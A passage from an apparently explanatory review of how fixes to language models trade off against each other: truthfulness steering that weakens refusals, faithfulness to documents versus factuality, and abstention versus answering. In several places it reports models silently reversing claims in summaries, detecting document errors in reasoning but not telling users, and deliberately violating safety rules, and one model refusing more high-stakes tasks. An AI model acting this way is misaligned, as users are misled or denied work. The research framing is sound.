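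For each question, the model wrote 40 explanations, and the researchers scored them with one of the tests. They then trained the model either to imitate the best explanation or, with DPO, to prefer the best over the worst. They used three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters and two sets of multiple-choice questions, OpenBookQA on science and LogiQA on logic. CC-SHAP served only for evaluation. A case in the following table is one combination of a model, a training method, a target test and another test. It counts as a gain if the score on the other test rose at all:

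| Trained for | Scored on | Gains, OpenBookQA | Gains, LogiQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered-reasoning test | Parametric test | 22 of 24 | 18 of 24 |
| Parametric test | Contextual tests | 24 of 30 | 23 of 25 |
| Altered-reasoning test | The other three altered-reasoning tests | 45 of 72 | 51 of 72 |

Gains on contextual tests carried over to the parametric test in 40 of 48 cases, well above the half or so expected if training moved the other scores at random. Among the four tests that alter the reasoning, gains carried over in closer to half of cases, even though these tests look more alike.

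The size of the gains varied too. On OpenBookQA, training for Filler Token produced about 83% of the parametric gain from direct training. On LogiQA, training for Early Answering produced only about 23%.

Sun and colleagues recommend the parametric test as a training target because its gains spread more consistently. The counts only weakly support this. The figure of 23 of 25 excludes Llama3.1-8B trained by imitation on LogiQA, where four of the five contextual scores fell. Including it gives 24 of 30 on LogiQA and 80% over both datasets, compared with 83% in the other direction. The parametric test also takes about 20 minutes per question on one processor, compared with a few seconds or less for the four tests that alter the reasoning.

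### What each test rewards

The clearest tension was between Adding Mistake, where a model does well by reacting to a change in its reasoning, and Paraphrasing, where it does well by ignoring one. After models were trained for Adding Mistake, their Paraphrasing scores fell in 8 of 12 cases, including all six on OpenBookQA.

The two goals are compatible in principle, because a model can react to a change of meaning and ignore a change of wording. Qwen2.5-7B came closer to doing both on LogiQA, where training for Adding Mistake raised both scores with both training methods. The losses in the other cases therefore do not reflect a strict conflict between the tests.

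The researchers read the explanations whose scores rose most to find out what the training had changed. Gains that appeared on several tests usually came from reasoning that better supported the chosen option. For example, one question asked what decaying vegetation helps make possible, and the model correctly chose gas-powered motors both before and after training. Before training, it wrote that the fuel for these motors had no specific connection to decaying vegetation, but afterward it explained that the fuel comes from decayed plants.

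Eight of the largest gains appeared only on Adding Mistake. In these cases, the model mostly removed redundant text, and the average explanation shrank from 899 to 730 characters while the answers stayed correct. A shorter explanation may depend more on each of its words, but it is not necessarily a better account of how the model reached its answer.

Sun and colleagues then tried to combine gains by merging models. They took two models trained for different tests and added together the changes that training had made to their weights. These are some of the scores for Llama3.1-8B on OpenBookQA. Higher is better in the first three columns, and zero is best in the last:

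| Trained for | Early Answering | Filler Token | Adding Mistake | Paraphrasing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.12 | 0.15 | 0.10 | −0.02 |
| Early Answering | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.00 |
| Filler Token | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.14 | −0.01 |
| Both, merged | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.04 |

The merged model improved far more on the first three consistency tests than either of the two models it combined, so training for a single test had left room for improvement on all three. But it did worse on Paraphrasing than the original model. The other five merged pairs did too, including the three that contained a model trained for Paraphrasing.

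Accuracy on OpenBookQA rose in every configuration, by 6 to 8 percentage points on average, and hardly changed on LogiQA. The study can't establish whether the explanations actually became more faithful, because there is no independent record of a model's reasoning to check them against. It also covers only multiple-choice questions, where a change of answer is easy to detect.

### Closing one gap between audiences and widening another

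A fix can also affect different measures of bias differently. In *When Objectives and Evaluators Disagree*, Islam (2026) studied messages about climate change that three language models wrote for particular audiences. The study paired messages that had the same topic, position and region but different audiences. In 660 pairs, the audiences were men and women, and in 1,980 pairs they were different age groups.

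The target measure was the Persuasion Bias Index (PBI), which a program computes from the words of one message:

PBI = agency + certainty + 0.1 × commands

The gap for a pair was the difference between its two scores. The other main measure was a framing score. A language model rated how much the two messages differed in assertiveness, certainty, directive force and warmth, each on a scale from 0 to 3, and the framing score was the average of the four ratings.

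Simple edits to the words that affect PBI cut the average gap from 0.727 to 0.309 for gender and from 0.744 to 0.298 for age. Islam also tested rewrites by a language model, Qwen2.5-7B, both with and without a filter that rejected those that failed to meet limits on PBI and on changes to the text. All three methods reduced the PBI gap, but the difference in framing grew according to both of the models that rated it:

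| Method | Gender, Gemma | Gender, Olmo | Age, Gemma | Age, Olmo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word edits | +0.053 | +0.063 | +0.041 | +0.053 |
| All rewrites | +0.090 | +0.103 | +0.068 | +0.094 |
| Filtered rewrites | +0.033 | +0.046 | +0.027 | +0.038 |

The index adds scores together, which suggests one way this could happen. Suppose one message scores 0.6 for agency and 0.2 for certainty, and its partner scores 0.3 and 0.2. Raising the partner's certainty to 0.5 brings both totals to 0.8. But the messages now differ in certainty as well as agency, so a reader may find them less alike than before. PBI also has no term for warmth, and Matsui Smola and Smola proved that any finite list of criteria misses some differences.

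If both audiences received the same message, both gaps would be zero, so the two measures can agree perfectly. Islam cites the fairness theorems of Chouldechova and of Kleinberg and colleagues as examples of criteria that can conflict, but those conflicts depend on base rates, which play no part here. Developers who want to keep some tailoring have less freedom, but the results do not show that the remaining goals conflict.

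A different procedure did reduce the difference in framing. Qwen proposed rewrites, and another model, DeepSeek-V3.1, rated their framing. The procedure accepted a rewrite only if DeepSeek's ratings showed a smaller difference, the PBI gap grew by no more than 0.10, and the text stayed close to the original. Gemma and Olmo, which had no part in writing or choosing the messages, then rated the results. Separate raters were needed because the procedure accepted only rewrites that DeepSeek had already rated as improvements.

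The first version rewrote only the message with the lower PBI. Gemma's ratings showed a clear improvement in three of four comparisons, and Olmo's in all four. A second version tried rewriting each message and kept the better rewrite. In a direct comparison using Gemma's ratings, the second version reduced the average framing difference for gender by 0.022, compared with 0.009 for the first. More than half of this advantage came from editing more pairs, which also risked changing what the messages meant. Automated checks flagged a possible change of meaning in 24% of all gender pairs, and one accepted rewrite changed the age group that the message addressed.

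These effects are tiny on a scale from 0 to 3, and Islam does not claim that a reader would notice them. Gemma and Olmo agreed exactly on 25% to 69% of pairs, depending on the question, and Olmo's ratings were higher on average. Islam therefore compared scores only within one evaluator, so that a constant difference between evaluators cancels out. In a small test with one human annotator, the correlations between the human and model ratings were only 0.21 to 0.35. PBI and the framing score moved in opposite directions under two evaluators, so that finding is fairly secure. Neither score shows which version is fairer to the recipients.

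### Truthfulness and refusal

A fix for one behavior can also weaken a quite different one. In *The Unintended Trade-off of AI Alignment*, Mahmoud, Khalil and colleagues (2025) tested whether making a model more truthful affects how often it refuses harmful requests. They applied two existing steering methods to Llama-3-8B. Both improved its factuality on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but also made it comply with more harmful requests.

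A third method let them vary the strength of the change. They found a direction in the model's activations associated with false answers and steered the model away from it. At a moderate strength, accuracy on TruthfulQA rose from 14.4% to 15.6%, and harmful compliance on one test rose from 0.8% to 2.2%. At the greatest strength, accuracy reached 26.1%, but harmful compliance rose much more, to 74.8%.

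To look for the cause, Mahmoud and colleagues disabled the model's attention heads one at a time and recorded whether correct or incorrect answers became less probable. They then did the same for refusals and harmful responses. Some of the heads that supported false answers also supported refusals. Steering the model toward truthful answers weakened these heads. In a separate test, suppressing them directly made the model refuse less often.

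This explains how one change could affect both behaviors, but it does not make them inseparable. A single head can carry several kinds of information, and a more precise change might alter one kind and leave the others alone. Mahmoud and colleagues tried this during fine-tuning. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into simpler features, to separate features for refusal from those for hallucination. They then changed each training update *g* to

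*g*′ = *g* − Π(*g*)

where Π(*g*) is the part of the update that lies along the refusal features. If an update moves 3 units along a refusal feature and 4 units at right angles to it, for example, the method keeps only the 4.

They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on harmless questions about everyday reasoning, once in the ordinary way with LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights, and once with this protection. The reasoning column gives average accuracy on seven tests, and the figures for TruthfulQA come from a multiple-choice version:

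| Training | Reasoning | TruthfulQA | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, StrongReject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.2% | 34.8% | 0.8% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary | 76.4% | 33.2% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| Protected | 75.1% | 36.5% | 0.6% | 0.0% |

The protected model kept most of the gain in reasoning, became slightly more truthful and refused at least as reliably as the original. In a harder test, a tenth of the training examples contained harmful answers. Harmful compliance on AdvBench rose to 55% after ordinary training but only to 4% with protection. Average reasoning accuracy was about two points lower with protection.

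The three goals can therefore improve together, so ordinary training did not have to reduce refusals. But the TruthfulQA score rose by only 1.7 points, and this experiment fine-tuned the model on everyday reasoning, while the problem first appeared under steering. It is still unknown whether protection would preserve refusals if truthfulness rose as much as it did under strong steering. Also, an automated classifier judged which responses were harmful, and the difference between 0.8% and 0.6% on AdvBench is about one request.

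### Trade-offs across many training runs

A trade-off looks more fundamental when it appears in many models trained in different ways. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) compares many training configurations for models that act as agents. Configurations that raised safety more tended to lower helpfulness more, and a linear fit explained 77% of the variation. Safety gains mostly survived later training for helpfulness, but training for both at once did not avoid the trade-off.

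All these configurations used DPO, so another method might do better. All the scores came from one benchmark. The study does not establish whether the cause is DPO, too little data or a real conflict between safety and helpfulness.

Training can improve one measure and worsen another when it changes a model more than it needs to. *Steer2Edit* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a whole model on a small set of truthful examples improved its TruthfulQA score modestly but usually made it less useful on other tasks. Fine-tuning for safety made the model refuse more requests, including harmless ones. The paper attributes both results to a broad shift in the model's answers, which a more selective method might avoid.

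The choice of training examples can have the same effect. Zahraei and colleagues used the same pairs of documents to test Tulu-3 models saved before and after DPO. The gap between how faithfully the models reported claims they agreed with and claims they did not grew from 6.3 to 26.1 percentage points in the 8-billion-parameter model, and from 4.2 to 31.2 in the 70-billion-parameter one. On safety-related documents that contradicted the larger model's knowledge, the share of its summaries that reversed the claim without notice also rose, from 6.2% to 46.9%.

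Zahraei and colleagues suggest that this behavior arose from preference data that ranked accurate summaries of objectionable claims as the worse response. If so, the damage came from how developers represented safety in the training pairs, and pairs that reward accurate reporting with a clear disclaimer might avoid some of it. This remedy is plausible, but they did not test it.

The other results may not hold for larger models. Sun and colleagues and Mahmoud and colleagues trained models with 8 billion parameters or fewer in their main experiments, and trade-offs can change with scale. In the Llama-3.1 family, for example, Zahraei and colleagues found a reporting gap more than three times as large at 70 billion parameters as at 8 billion. A larger model may show a conflict that a small one doesn't, but it may also have room to separate behaviors that a small one combines.

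Automated judges can also mislead researchers, because a fix can change the kind of text being judged. Suppose training makes a model's answers longer and more accurate. If the judge counts every unsupported detail as a hallucination, hallucination could appear to rise along with factuality when the model has only added a few true details. To rule this out, researchers can have people label a sample of answers from before and after training, using the criterion the judge is supposed to apply.

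## Following a supplied document versus stating the truth

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, each with a document that contains an answer, and 10 of the documents are wrong. On 90 questions, the same answer can match both the document and the truth. On the other 10, a single answer can match only one of them. Source faithfulness and factuality, each measured as a percentage of all 100 answers, therefore add up to at most 90 + 90 + 10, or 190%. In general, if a share *c* of the documents contradict the truth,

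source faithfulness + factuality ≤ 200% − *c*

The 190% limit on the sum of the two scores follows from arithmetic, so it holds however a developer trains, prompts or steers the model. A model that always follows the document can score 100% on faithfulness and 90% on factuality, and one that always states the truth can score the reverse. A model that scores 80% on both is 30 points below the limit, so the limit doesn't explain its low scores, and a better method or more knowledge could raise both.

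The limit matters only if one answer has to meet both standards. If the user states which standard applies, the model can aim for that one. The model can also answer in two parts, such as "The document gives Jeddah, but the capital is Riyadh." An evaluator can then check the first part against the document and the second against the facts, and both scores can reach 100%.

Reich and Vijaykumar similarly reconciled two fairness criteria by applying one to a score and the other to a decision. Both solutions are limited because a court must still act on one decision, and a program that fills in a form needs one capital city. A two-part answer also requires the model to have learned the truth, or at least to detect that the document disagrees with what it learned in training.

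### How fixes make models follow documents

Developers often want a model to follow a document closely, because the document may be newer than the training data or private to a company. One way to train this is to change a fact in a document, then use direct preference optimization (DPO) to favor a response that gives the changed fact over one that gives the original.

In *SFAD*, Chen, Wang and Hu (2026) combined 18,000 examples from ConFiQA, the collection with planted errors, with 18,000 pairs that contain subtler mistakes. They created the rejected responses by splitting a response into single facts and corrupting some of them by swapping a name, changing a number or reversing a relationship. For example, if a document reports that sales rose to 40 million, the rejected response might give 45 million or report that sales fell.

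The same training can work on one model and fail on another. *Beyond Black-Box Interventions* (2025) reports tests of Context-DPO, one of the methods that Si and colleagues compared with CANOE. Context-DPO raised the share of Llama-3.1-8B's answers that exactly matched the altered document from 49.0% to 76.7% on simple ConFiQA questions, and from 22.5% to 67.7% on questions with several altered facts. It changed none of Qwen3-8B's scores by more than 0.3 points. CANOE raised Qwen3-8B's score on the simple questions from 64.2% to 86.5%, so the model could learn the behavior, and the problem was in Context-DPO or in how the researchers applied it.

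Context-aware decoding (CAD) needs no training. It computes the probability of each possible next word *v* with and without the document, then amplifies the difference:

final(*v*) ∝ with(*v*) × [with(*v*) / without(*v*)]^α

Suppose a model without a document gives Riyadh a probability of 95% and Jeddah 5%. With the faulty document, it gives Riyadh 60% and Jeddah 40%, so Riyadh, the true answer, is still more likely. The document has made Jeddah 8 times as likely as before and Riyadh 0.63 times as likely. If α is 1, Jeddah's weight is 0.4 × 8, or 3.2, and Riyadh's is 0.6 × 0.63, or 0.38. Jeddah then has a probability of 89%, and the model gives the document's answer.

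This can cause errors even on ordinary questions. Chen and colleagues found that CAD lowered Qwen3-14B's score on TriviaQA, which consists of trivia questions, from 53.9 to 41.4, although it raised a measure of agreement between summaries and their articles from 72.9 to 84.3. AdaCAD, a version that amplifies the document's influence more when the two sets of probabilities differ more, raised the TriviaQA score to 82.1, so the loss was a weakness of CAD. Chen and colleagues reached 85.1 by training a small model to follow documents and using it to correct the larger one when the two disagreed and the small model was confident.

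AdaCAD does much worse when the supplied information is false. Pham Van and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, gave Llama-3.1-8B lists of facts in which the one needed for the answer was wrong. In the 267 cases where the model had answered correctly without the list, it gave a wrong answer with the list 19.9% of the time under ordinary decoding, 47.9% with CAD and 69.7% with AdaCAD. Factuality, measured as the share of correct answers, stayed between 11% and 13%, so the two fixes mostly turned abstentions into false answers, which would leave a user who wanted the truth worse off.

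### Ignoring a document and misreading it

A model can pay more attention to a document and still misread it. *FaithfulRAG*, published in June 2025, describes two kinds of error on questions whose documents contain a substituted answer:

- Over-confidence error: the model gives the same answer as it did without the document, so it has apparently ignored the document.
- Incorrect-match error: the model changes its answer to something in the document, but picks the wrong item.

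If an altered article gives Jeddah as the Saudi capital and mentions Mecca as a holy city, answering "Riyadh" to a question about the capital is an over-confidence error, and answering "Mecca" is an incorrect match.

The table shows how often Llama-3.1-8B made these errors on altered versions of two question sets, as a percentage of all answers. COIECD is an earlier decoding method that adjusts the document's influence when it detects a conflict. The last column includes other kinds of error.

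| Test | Method | Over-confidence | Incorrect match | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSiQue | None | 13.6 | 5.2 | 32.1 |
| MuSiQue | COIECD | 5.7 | 17.7 | 34.1 |
| MuSiQue | FaithfulRAG | 7.4 | 6.0 | 21.4 |
| SQuAD | None | 16.4 | 7.1 | 30.5 |
| SQuAD | COIECD | 7.2 | 20.2 | 35.0 |
| SQuAD | FaithfulRAG | 9.0 | 3.1 | 15.5 |

On average, COIECD cut over-confidence errors by 8.6 percentage points, but incorrect matches rose by 12.8 points, so the model made more errors overall. FaithfulRAG reduced over-confidence errors by 6.8 points and incorrect matches by 1.6 points on average, although incorrect matches rose slightly on MuSiQue.

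FaithfulRAG has the model write down what it learned in training about the question and break this into separate facts. The method then finds the parts of the document most similar to those facts, and the model drafts an answer from those parts. If the model judges the draft unreliable or incomplete, it adds more of the document and reasons through the question again. The method also slightly improved accuracy with unaltered documents, from 84.0% to 85.3% on MuSiQue and from 95.2% to 96.6% on SQuAD.

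The answers "Riyadh" and "Mecca" both differ from the altered document, so greater faithfulness does not explain the increase in incorrect matches. FaithfulRAG does, however, count an answer as correct when it matches the supplied text, even if the answer is false. In one example, the model was asked what happens when a planet spins faster after a meteorite impact, and the supplied text said that the planet's gravity becomes stronger. The model wrote correct facts about angular momentum, then answered that gravity would become stronger. The test counts this as correct, but the real effect would be shorter days.

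### Letting the user's instruction decide

Intent-Guided Decoding, the August 2026 method by Jin and colleagues described earlier, combines the model's probabilities under three kinds of prompt, called branches. The user branch contains the original request and the full document. In the document branch, the model must answer from the passage that seems most relevant. The memory branch leaves out the document and averages the probabilities from three differently worded prompts.

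The method first drafts one short answer from the document and another from memory. It returns the memory answer immediately if three conditions hold: the memory prompts mostly agree, the memory branch finds that answer at least three times as likely as the document's, and the user branch does not prefer the document's answer. Otherwise, it corrects the user branch word by word. It makes no correction where the document and memory branches have similar probabilities. Where they differ, these odds determine the direction:

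odds for the document = *d*/(1 − *d*) × (document branch's confidence / memory branch's confidence)

A branch is confident if it puts most of the probability on a few words. The value of *d* is 0.9 if the user wants the model to follow the document strictly and 0.3 if the user wants the truth. When both branches are equally confident, the odds are 9 to 1 for the document at *d* = 0.9 and 7 to 3 for memory at *d* = 0.3. But if the document branch is three times as confident as the memory branch, the odds at *d* = 0.3 become 9 to 7 for the document. The method then weakens the correction if the passage gives little support for the document's answer or if the memory answers conflict.

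Jin and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on six sets of questions. They report 500 questions per set, although the half-point scores on NQ-Swap imply a different number there. Three sets have correct documents and three have misleading ones. The truth-seeking instruction warned that the document might be misleading. For misleading documents, a strict answer had to match the document and a truth-seeking answer had to match the world. These are the percentages of correct answers for Qwen3-32B:

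| Test | Truth-seeking, ordinary | Truth-seeking, with fix | Strict, ordinary | Strict, with fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KILT-NQ (correct) | 74.8 | 72.2 | 72.6 | 69.4 |
| TriviaQA (correct) | 88.8 | 84.8 | 89.4 | 86.8 |
| SQuAD (correct) | 90.4 | 89.8 | 91.0 | 90.0 |
| ConflictBank (misleading) | 15.0 | 50.2 | 83.2 | 87.2 |
| NQ-Swap (misleading) | 27.0 | 71.5 | 63.0 | 72.5 |
| CounterFact (misleading) | 10.0 | 75.4 | 99.0 | 99.6 |

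The same fix can help a model either state the truth or follow a supplied document. Under the truth-seeking instruction, every model improved by at least 13 points on every misleading set, and the largest gain was 65.4 points on CounterFact. Under the strict instruction, the fix never reduced agreement with misleading documents and raised it by up to 18 points.

Even with the fix, no answer can match both the document and the truth, because every document in the misleading sets contradicts the truth. The shares of answers that match each can therefore add up to at most 100%. Under the truth-seeking instruction, the models gave the document's answer 57.9% of the time and the true one 25.8%. With the fix, these figures were 22.5% and 58.3%. The total fell slightly, from 83.7% to 80.8%, but far more answers were true, as the user had asked.

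The truth-seeking correction also lowered accuracy with correct documents, by 0.6 to 7.2 points depending on the model and test. Qwen3-32B lost an average of 2.4 points with correct documents and gained 48.4 with misleading ones, so the correction would raise its overall accuracy if more than about 5% of documents were misleading. For the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4, the threshold is about 14%. These estimates are rough because the correct and misleading documents came with different questions.

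Some newer models can follow such an instruction without special decoding, at least in a simple test. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) placed one false sentence before each question, such as a wrong name for a film's director. The table shows how often five models gave the false answer. The column without an instruction covers 450 questions, and the other columns cover 100 of those.

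| Model | No instruction | Use only the document | Use your own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 100% | 6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 100% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 100% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 100% | 71% |

The last column does not measure accuracy. Without the false sentence, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, so many answers that avoided the false name were probably also wrong. The instruction can stop a model from copying a false sentence, but the model still has to know the correct answer to give it.

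Longer and more plausible passages may be harder to disregard. In *Task Matters* (2025), Sun, Bai and Dredze told GPT-5.2 to rely on its own knowledge, and counted an answer as correct if it matched the answer the model had consistently given before. Accuracy was 89.2% when the passage agreed with that answer, 71.8% when it disagreed and was implausible, and 33.7% when it disagreed and was plausible. Stronger wording changed the scores but not this pattern. The studies used different models and different texts, so they do not show whether GPT-5.5 would resist a plausible passage better than GPT-5.2 did.

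Models need little correction to follow the source on some tasks. *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026) reports that nine open models were almost as faithful when putting false data into words as when the data were true. The difference was 0.049 points, about 1% of the scale, and instructing the models to treat the data as authoritative did not reduce it. When another language model judged the same texts, the difference was 0.177. Comparison with human labels showed that the judges favored true inputs by more than 0.049 points, so the nine models may hardly differ in how faithful they are to true and false data.

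### When the user does not state a preference

Many requests do not specify whether the model should follow a document or correct it. Pham Van and Tran recount that in May 2024 a search engine advised people to put glue in pizza sauce. The answer was faithful to a joke on a forum, but someone who asks for cooking advice presumably wants advice that works. Other users may want both. Someone who asks for a health leaflet based on a report, for example, probably wants the leaflet to follow the report, but would also want a warning if the report contained a dangerous mistake.

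A two-part answer would work in all of these cases if models gave one without being asked. *Choosing a Side is not Enough* (Luo, Rath and colleagues, 2026) tested whether five models do this: GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.5 Flash, Qwen3.6-27B and DeepSeek V4 Pro. The researchers chose 86 questions on health, psychology and economics that every model answered correctly at least 80% of the time. Another model then wrote documents supporting a plausible wrong answer. The five models knew enough to notice the errors, so missing knowledge cannot explain most of their failures.

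In a multiple-choice test that also included two older sets of questions, the models had to choose an answer and justify it in a few sentences. On most sets, they usually chose the document's answer. Only about a third of the responses mentioned that the document conflicted with what the model knew. GPT-5.4 mentioned the conflict most often. Gemini, Qwen and DeepSeek noted it more often in their reasoning than in the justification for the user, so they sometimes detected the conflict without reporting it. Training or prompting them to report the conflicts they detect might help, although Luo and colleagues did not test this.

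They also gave the models more realistic tasks, such as updating personal notes or drafting an official leaflet. GPT-5.4 usually did the task and corrected the error. Claude Sonnet 5 refused more of the high-stakes tasks, but when it did them, it was less likely to mention the error. Across all five models, the share of responses that flagged the conflict fell from nearly 100% for the least plausible documents to about 25% for the most plausible ones. Users are also least likely to notice the most plausible errors.

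The models rated the documents' plausibility, so an expert might have ranked them differently. They also occasionally reported a conflict when the document supported the correct answer. If a fix made warnings more frequent but many of the new ones were false, users might stop reading warnings.

Models can have difficulty presenting two answers even when the supplied text contains both. In another test from *Task Matters*, the models received two contradictory passages and had to select both answers for a full score. GPT-5.2 scored 59.7 out of 100 when both passages were plausible and 66.6 when one was not. In 2023, Neeman and colleagues trained a model called DisentQA to give one answer from the document and one from memory, but it did not explain how the answers were related or which one to trust.

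### When the model cannot tell which source is right

Even a user who clearly wants the truth may get the wrong answer if the model can't tell whether to trust the document or its own knowledge. Pham Van and Tran proved that no fixed rule for choosing between them is best everywhere. They score a right answer as 1, a wrong one as −1 and an abstention as 0. If a share π of documents are right, any fixed rule has an average score of

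*S*(π) = π*S*(1) + (1 − π)*S*(0)

where *S*(1) is its average score with right documents and *S*(0) its average score with wrong ones. As π changes, this gives a straight line. Always following the document gives 2π − 1, which is 0.8 when 90% of documents are right and −0.6 when 20% are. If the model's own knowledge is right 60% of the time regardless of the document, always using it gives 0.2. Following the document is therefore better only when more than 60% of documents are right. Someone who knows π can switch between the rules and do at least as well as either of them in every case.

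To test this, Pham Van and Tran built GRACE, which pairs each question with four versions of a list of facts from the database Wikidata. The list includes the fact needed to answer the question, omits it, replaces it with a false one, or includes both. The model's knowledge is the same in all four cases, so any change in its score comes from the list. None of 13 existing methods did well with both correct and false lists.

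A large disagreement between the document and the model's knowledge does not show which is right. AdaCAD amplifies the document in proportion to this disagreement. When the list was false, the average disagreement in Llama-3.1-8B was about the same on questions the model could answer correctly by itself (0.375) as on questions it could not (0.367). Intent-Guided Decoding also measures disagreement, but uses it only to decide when to intervene. The direction of the intervention depends on the instruction and on how confident each branch is, and a confident branch can still be wrong.

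Pham Van and Tran's own method gathers evidence about what the model knows before it answers. The model writes notes on the supplied facts six times, since it is more likely to repeat a fact it knows than one it has guessed. A small trained network estimates the probability that each note is true. The model then gives both the document's answer and its own, and explains how they relate. If the user needs a single answer, a separate classifier estimates the probability that each candidate answer is right, and abstains if no probability exceeds 50%.

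The user also states what share of documents are likely to be right, and the method uses this to adjust the probabilities of answers from the document. The classifier was fitted to data in which 25% of documents were right (odds of 1 to 3). If the user expects 75% to be right (odds of 3 to 1), those odds are nine times as high, so the method multiplies the odds for the document's answer by nine. An answer to which the classifier gave a probability of 40% (odds of 2 to 3) would rise to 86% (odds of 6 to 1).

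The method scored 45.3 points on GRACE with Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, measured as the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, while the best existing method scored 29.4. But it needs a realistic estimate of how many documents are right, which an organization might get by checking a sample. Its probabilities also transferred poorly to ClashEval, a test that uses ordinary passages instead of lists of facts. With Llama-3.1-8B, the classifier gave answers an average 49% probability of being right, but only 18% were.

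The approach also depends on the model having useful knowledge to compare with the document. On a set of questions about housing law, the Qwen model was wrong 60% of the time without a document. Pham Van and Tran's method scored 2.0 on this set, while the model scored 11.4 when it read the supplied text without the method. Setting the expected share of correct documents to 99% raised the method's score to 8.8, because it then relied less on what the model knew.

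## Answering versus abstaining

A model without a reliable document or reliable knowledge can still avoid a false statement by abstaining. But unless it can distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones, it has to withhold both, so fixes that reduce false answers usually reduce correct ones too.

### Separating right answers from wrong ones

Suppose two models face the same 100 questions. Each would get 75 right and 25 wrong, and each has high, medium or low confidence in every answer. One model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones much better than the other's:

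| Confidence | Weak separation, right | Weak separation, wrong | Strong separation, right | Strong separation, wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 36 | 4 | 49 | 1 |
| Medium | 30 | 10 | 24 | 6 |
| Low | 9 | 11 | 2 | 18 |

If both models abstain when their confidence is low, the model with weak separation loses 9 right answers and avoids 11 wrong ones, while the model with strong separation loses 2 right answers and avoids 18 wrong ones. To get down to 4 errors, the model with weak separation must answer only when its confidence is high, which leaves 36 right answers. The other model can also answer half of its medium-confidence questions, which gives it about 61 right answers with the same 4 errors. It has a better tradeoff between right answers and errors, although both models would get the same number right if they answered every question.

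Calibration does not reveal this difference. The model with weak separation is perfectly calibrated if it states confidences of 90%, 75% and 45% for its three groups, and so is the other model if it states 98%, 80% and 10%. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones discrimination. A model that is right 60% of the time and has 60% confidence in every answer is perfectly calibrated but has none of this ability.

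AUROC, a common measure of discrimination, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Random confidence scores give 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The two models in the table score about 0.72 and 0.92. According to Yona and colleagues, published values for realistic factual questions mostly lie between 0.70 and 0.85.

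A simulation of 25,000 answers, 25% of them wrong, tested how many right answers are lost when a model abstains to avoid wrong ones. The confidence scores were almost perfectly calibrated, so that any loss would come from poor discrimination between right and wrong answers. With an AUROC of 0.71, cutting wrong answers from 25% to 5% of all questions meant withholding 52% of the right ones. The share withheld fell to about 28% at an AUROC of 0.85 and to under 5% at 0.95 or above.

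These percentages depend on the distributions the researchers chose for the simulation, and some published AUROC values come from older models such as GPT-4. Yona and colleagues conjecture that models may lack the information to separate their right and wrong answers perfectly. As evidence, they cite an experiment by Joglekar and colleagues, who trained models to confess to deliberate violations of safety rules. The training did not carry over to hallucinations, perhaps because the models could not detect those errors. Other researchers think that a model's activations do contain this information and that better methods could extract it. If so, the present frontier is a limit of current methods, and models could abstain more accurately without learning new facts.

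Recognizing a gap in knowledge can be easier than filling it. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of a question asked in Māori. A small model that knows no Māori can simply answer "I don't know", while a model that knows some has to work out whether it knows enough to answer.

A fix that only makes a model abstain more moves it along the same frontier. In the table, the model with weak separation would go from 75 right and 25 wrong answers to 66 right and 14 wrong, and reporting only the errors would make this look like progress. Yona and colleagues recommend comparing fixes at the same error rate. A fix has improved the frontier if the model gives more right answers at that error rate than it did before. Researchers can check this by plotting right answers against wrong ones at every confidence cutoff. Two models with the same AUROC can lose different numbers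 of right answers at a given error rate, so AUROC alone is not enough.

### When a guess is worth the risk

The best point on a frontier depends on how much harm an error does. Suppose a right answer scores 1, an abstention scores 0, and a wrong answer costs a penalty *L*. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right, its expected score is

*p* − (1 − *p*)*L*

Answering is better than abstaining when this is above zero. Rearranging gives *p*(1 + *L*) > *L*, so a model should answer only if

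*p* > *L*/(1 + *L*)

With a penalty of 3, for example, the threshold is 3/4. The following table applies the rule to the two models with 100 questions each:

| Penalty for an error | Answer if confidence exceeds | Best score, weak separation | Best score, strong separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 75 | 75 |
| 1 | 50% | 52 | 66 |
| 3 | 75% | 24 | 52 |
| 9 | 90% | 0 | 40 |

The models tie when wrong answers carry no penalty, so a test that counts only right answers doesn't show that one model is better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. Such a test also rewards guessing. A model that guesses someone's birthday at random has about a 1 in 365 chance of being right, while abstaining always scores zero.

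Kalai and colleagues blame this kind of scoring for the errors that remain in finished products. They examined ten tests that influential leaderboards use and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for admitting uncertainty. Even WildBench may give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 out of 10, because that answer does not help the user, and give a fair response with factual errors a 5 or 6. A developer who chooses models by such scores would reject a fix that made a model abstain more appropriately.

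No single penalty suits every question. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than inventing the weight limit of an elevator. They therefore propose an "open rubric", which states the scoring rule in each question so that a model can guess on one and abstain on another. The rule can penalize errors or reward abstaining. For example, a reward of 0.75 for abstaining, with zero for an error, leads to the same decisions as a penalty of 3.

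### Telling models how an error will count

Kalai and colleagues tested this idea with SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. In a comparison of two OpenAI models, they first gave no scoring rule and then told the models that only right answers would count, so they should guess if unsure:

| Model | Instruction | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | None | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
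| o4-mini | None | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | Guess if unsure | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |
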